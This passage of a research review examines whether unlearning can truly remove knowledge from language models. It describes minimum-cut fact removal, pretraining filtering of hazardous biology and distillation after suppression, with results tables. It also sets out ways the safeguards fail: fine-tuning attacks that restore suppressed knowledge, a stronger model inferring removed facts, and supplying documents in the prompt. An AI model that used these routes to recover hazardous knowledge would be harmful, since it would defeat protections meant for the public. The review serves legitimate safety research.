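A developer who tested NPO only with direct questions would conclude that most of the knowledge was gone, but the model still answered most questions of two other kinds correctly. PALU had the opposite pattern on elimination questions. No single kind of question was the hardest for every method, so an evaluator has to try several.

Some of the right answers may be lucky guesses. A model that has forgotten a person's nationality could still guess from the name that the person is from Europe, and elimination questions narrow the choice. Several scores were negative, meaning accuracy rose after unlearning. This suggests the training also changed how the models approached some kinds of question.

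Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing reasoning models, because Qwen3 models can reason before they answer. However, its scores measure correct answers, not leaks in the reasoning trace. The other evidence on deducible facts comes from base models and from models tested with direct or multiple-choice questions.

### Choosing which facts to cut

If a target has many supporting facts, deleting all of them would do a lot of damage. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, look for the cheapest set that breaks every route to the target. They search the model for chains of facts that lead to it, using both its replies and names decoded from its internal activity. After another model has checked that each chain supports the target, they choose a minimum cut:

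C* = the set C with the smallest Σ c(t) that contains at least one fact from every chain

The sum runs over the facts t in the set, and the cost c(t) is the model's confidence in each. In the example, there are two routes from Ann to Carl, one through Bea alone and one through Dan and then Bea. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Ann is Bea's mother, 0.6 that Ann is Dan's and 0.8 that Bea is Carl's. Both routes end with "Bea is Carl's mother", so cutting that fact alone blocks both, for a total of 0.8. Cutting both of Ann's links instead would give a total of 1.5.

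The tests used two recent open models and 100 target facts about Harry Potter, chosen because they had many supporting chains. The table shows the results with gradient ascent as the underlying method. A chain counts as broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong, and partly broken if the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact falls.

| Model and facts removed | Chains broken | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning score |
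|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, target only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 4 31B, target only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

Gemma got a perfect score for broken chains when it could no longer reason at all, just as collapsed traces score well on other forgetting measures. The minimum cut avoided that collapse but left many chains at least partly intact. On Qwen, removing only the targets had already broken most of the chains as a side effect, and the cut raised the score by 13 points but did some damage to nearby facts.

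The search also misses some supporting chains. It found chains for 93% of the targets on Gemma and 96% on Qwen, but fewer in total than a search of a prepared map of the books' facts. On Qwen, the average score across five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. The evaluation used multiple-choice questions about the supporting facts and didn't test whether the models could reason their way to the targets, so it may miss what a reasoning model could still infer.

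### Why stronger reasoning makes this harder

The closure of a set of facts is fixed by the facts and the rules, but how much of it anyone can reach depends on how well they reason. If a model gets each step of an inference right 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a six-step chain in about 53% of attempts, compared with about 94% at 99% per step. A model that writes down its intermediate conclusions can also reason onward from each one, as it does with two-hop questions.

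A better reasoner can also draw on more rules, including ones that usually hold but have exceptions. For example, two people with the same surname, home town and childhood address are probably related, even if no single fact establishes it. Wei and colleagues found that more targets could be inferred when they included facts the model was less sure of. With 50 to 100 related facts to consider, their judge sometimes found inferences that human raters had missed, but on other targets it overlooked steps that the raters saw. One reasoner may therefore be able to work out removed knowledge from the remaining facts when another cannot.

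A user can collect facts from an unlearned model and have a stronger model do the reasoning, as Wei and colleagues did. This is a particular problem for open models, because their released weights stay the same while the models available to analyse their answers improve. This is still more an argument than a measured result, because none of these studies applied a series of increasingly capable reasoners to the same unlearned model.

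### Never learning it in the first place

Developers can keep the material out of training instead of suppressing it afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on potentially dangerous biology. The stronger version of their filter removed every document with at least two keywords from a list, or about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version sent some of the documents flagged by keywords to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

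Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' general abilities. On the filtered subject, they scored at chance level when they had to judge possible answers one at a time. O'Brien and colleagues avoided relying on the standard version of WMDP because always picking the longest option scores 46% on its biology questions. This is also a reason to be cautious about the WMDP results for RMU and R²MU.

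The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. That is more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after training could withstand. Ordinary training on Wikipedia articles didn't increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text.

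The models' resistance is relative to the size of the attacks, however. Each retraining attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which is very little compared with training a model and well within a small organisation's means. The models were also small and had no reasoning training. A stronger model trained on the same filtered text might work out some of the missing material from general biology, so the experiment doesn't show that the removed knowledge can't be deduced.

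Filtering also requires the developer to know what to exclude before training begins, so it can't satisfy a later request to erase someone's data unless the developer retrains the model. When O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately wrong documents in place of the missing text, the filtered models often scored higher on the dangerous questions, perhaps because they had picked up cues for guessing.

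### Copying only what the model still shows

Lee and colleagues propose a method that takes less compute to reach a similar result in a model that has already learned the material. A developer first suppresses the unwanted ability, then trains a fresh network to copy the suppressed model's outputs. The new network learns the abilities the old one still shows, but not the suppressed one. In some tests, it took nearly as long to learn that ability as a model that had never had it.

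Training a new network from nothing is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Here θ_suppressed is the weights after ordinary unlearning, N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to replace and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. Training on the suppressed model's outputs then restores the useful abilities. Higher values of α made the unlearning harder to reverse, but restoring the useful abilities took more computation. At its strongest, the method was as hard to reverse as perfect filtering and used 60% to 80% of the computation of retraining, with labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

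Those figures come from small models on the language and arithmetic tasks. The method also slowed relearning of hazardous knowledge in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but the general-knowledge score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model with too little data, equal to 0.015% of what Google had trained it on.

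Training a new network to copy a suppressed model's outputs doesn't remove facts that can be deduced from those outputs. If the suppressed model still says that Ann is Bea's mother and Bea is Carl's mother, the new network learns both facts, which together imply that Ann is Carl's grandmother. With a reasoning model, the developer would also have to clean the reasoning traces before training the new network to copy them. Lee and colleagues didn't test models that write traces.

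### Whether precise removal is a sound goal

The case against precise removal is that a strong reasoner can undo it by working out the missing fact from related ones. Removing a fact may therefore require removing many others, most of them harmless and some of them about other people. Wei and colleagues found that when unlearning left the surrounding knowledge largely intact, the supporting facts mostly survived too. Qian and colleagues tested six methods and saw a similar conflict between removing knowledge and preserving reasoning ability. On the Llama model, PALU removed the knowledge well and made it hard to recover but halved the model's reasoning score, while RMU kept 99% of the score but left much of the knowledge in place.

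A model can help with something it doesn't know. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a helpful document. On this view, developers should focus less on what a model knows and more on who can use it and what it is allowed to do.

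One reply is that making knowledge harder to recover is worthwhile even when recovery remains possible, because many people who would misuse a model won't retrain it, collect scattered facts or find the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that anyone who can search for a dangerous document could read it without the model, so the model adds less. A strong reasoner may still add a good deal by explaining the document or filling its gaps. For a model that stays on a company's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive material.

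The argument against removal is also much stronger for knowledge that a model can work out from what it keeps. A model may be able to derive a laboratory method from general science, or the identity of someone's grandmother from a family tree, but it can't derive a person's telephone number or password from general knowledge. If the weights no longer hold such a detail and no retained text contains it, better reasoning won't bring it back. Precise removal is therefore a reasonable goal for arbitrary personal details, provided that the developer tests whether they were removed or only suppressed. It is a poor goal for hazardous knowledge that a capable model could derive from subjects it is supposed to keep.
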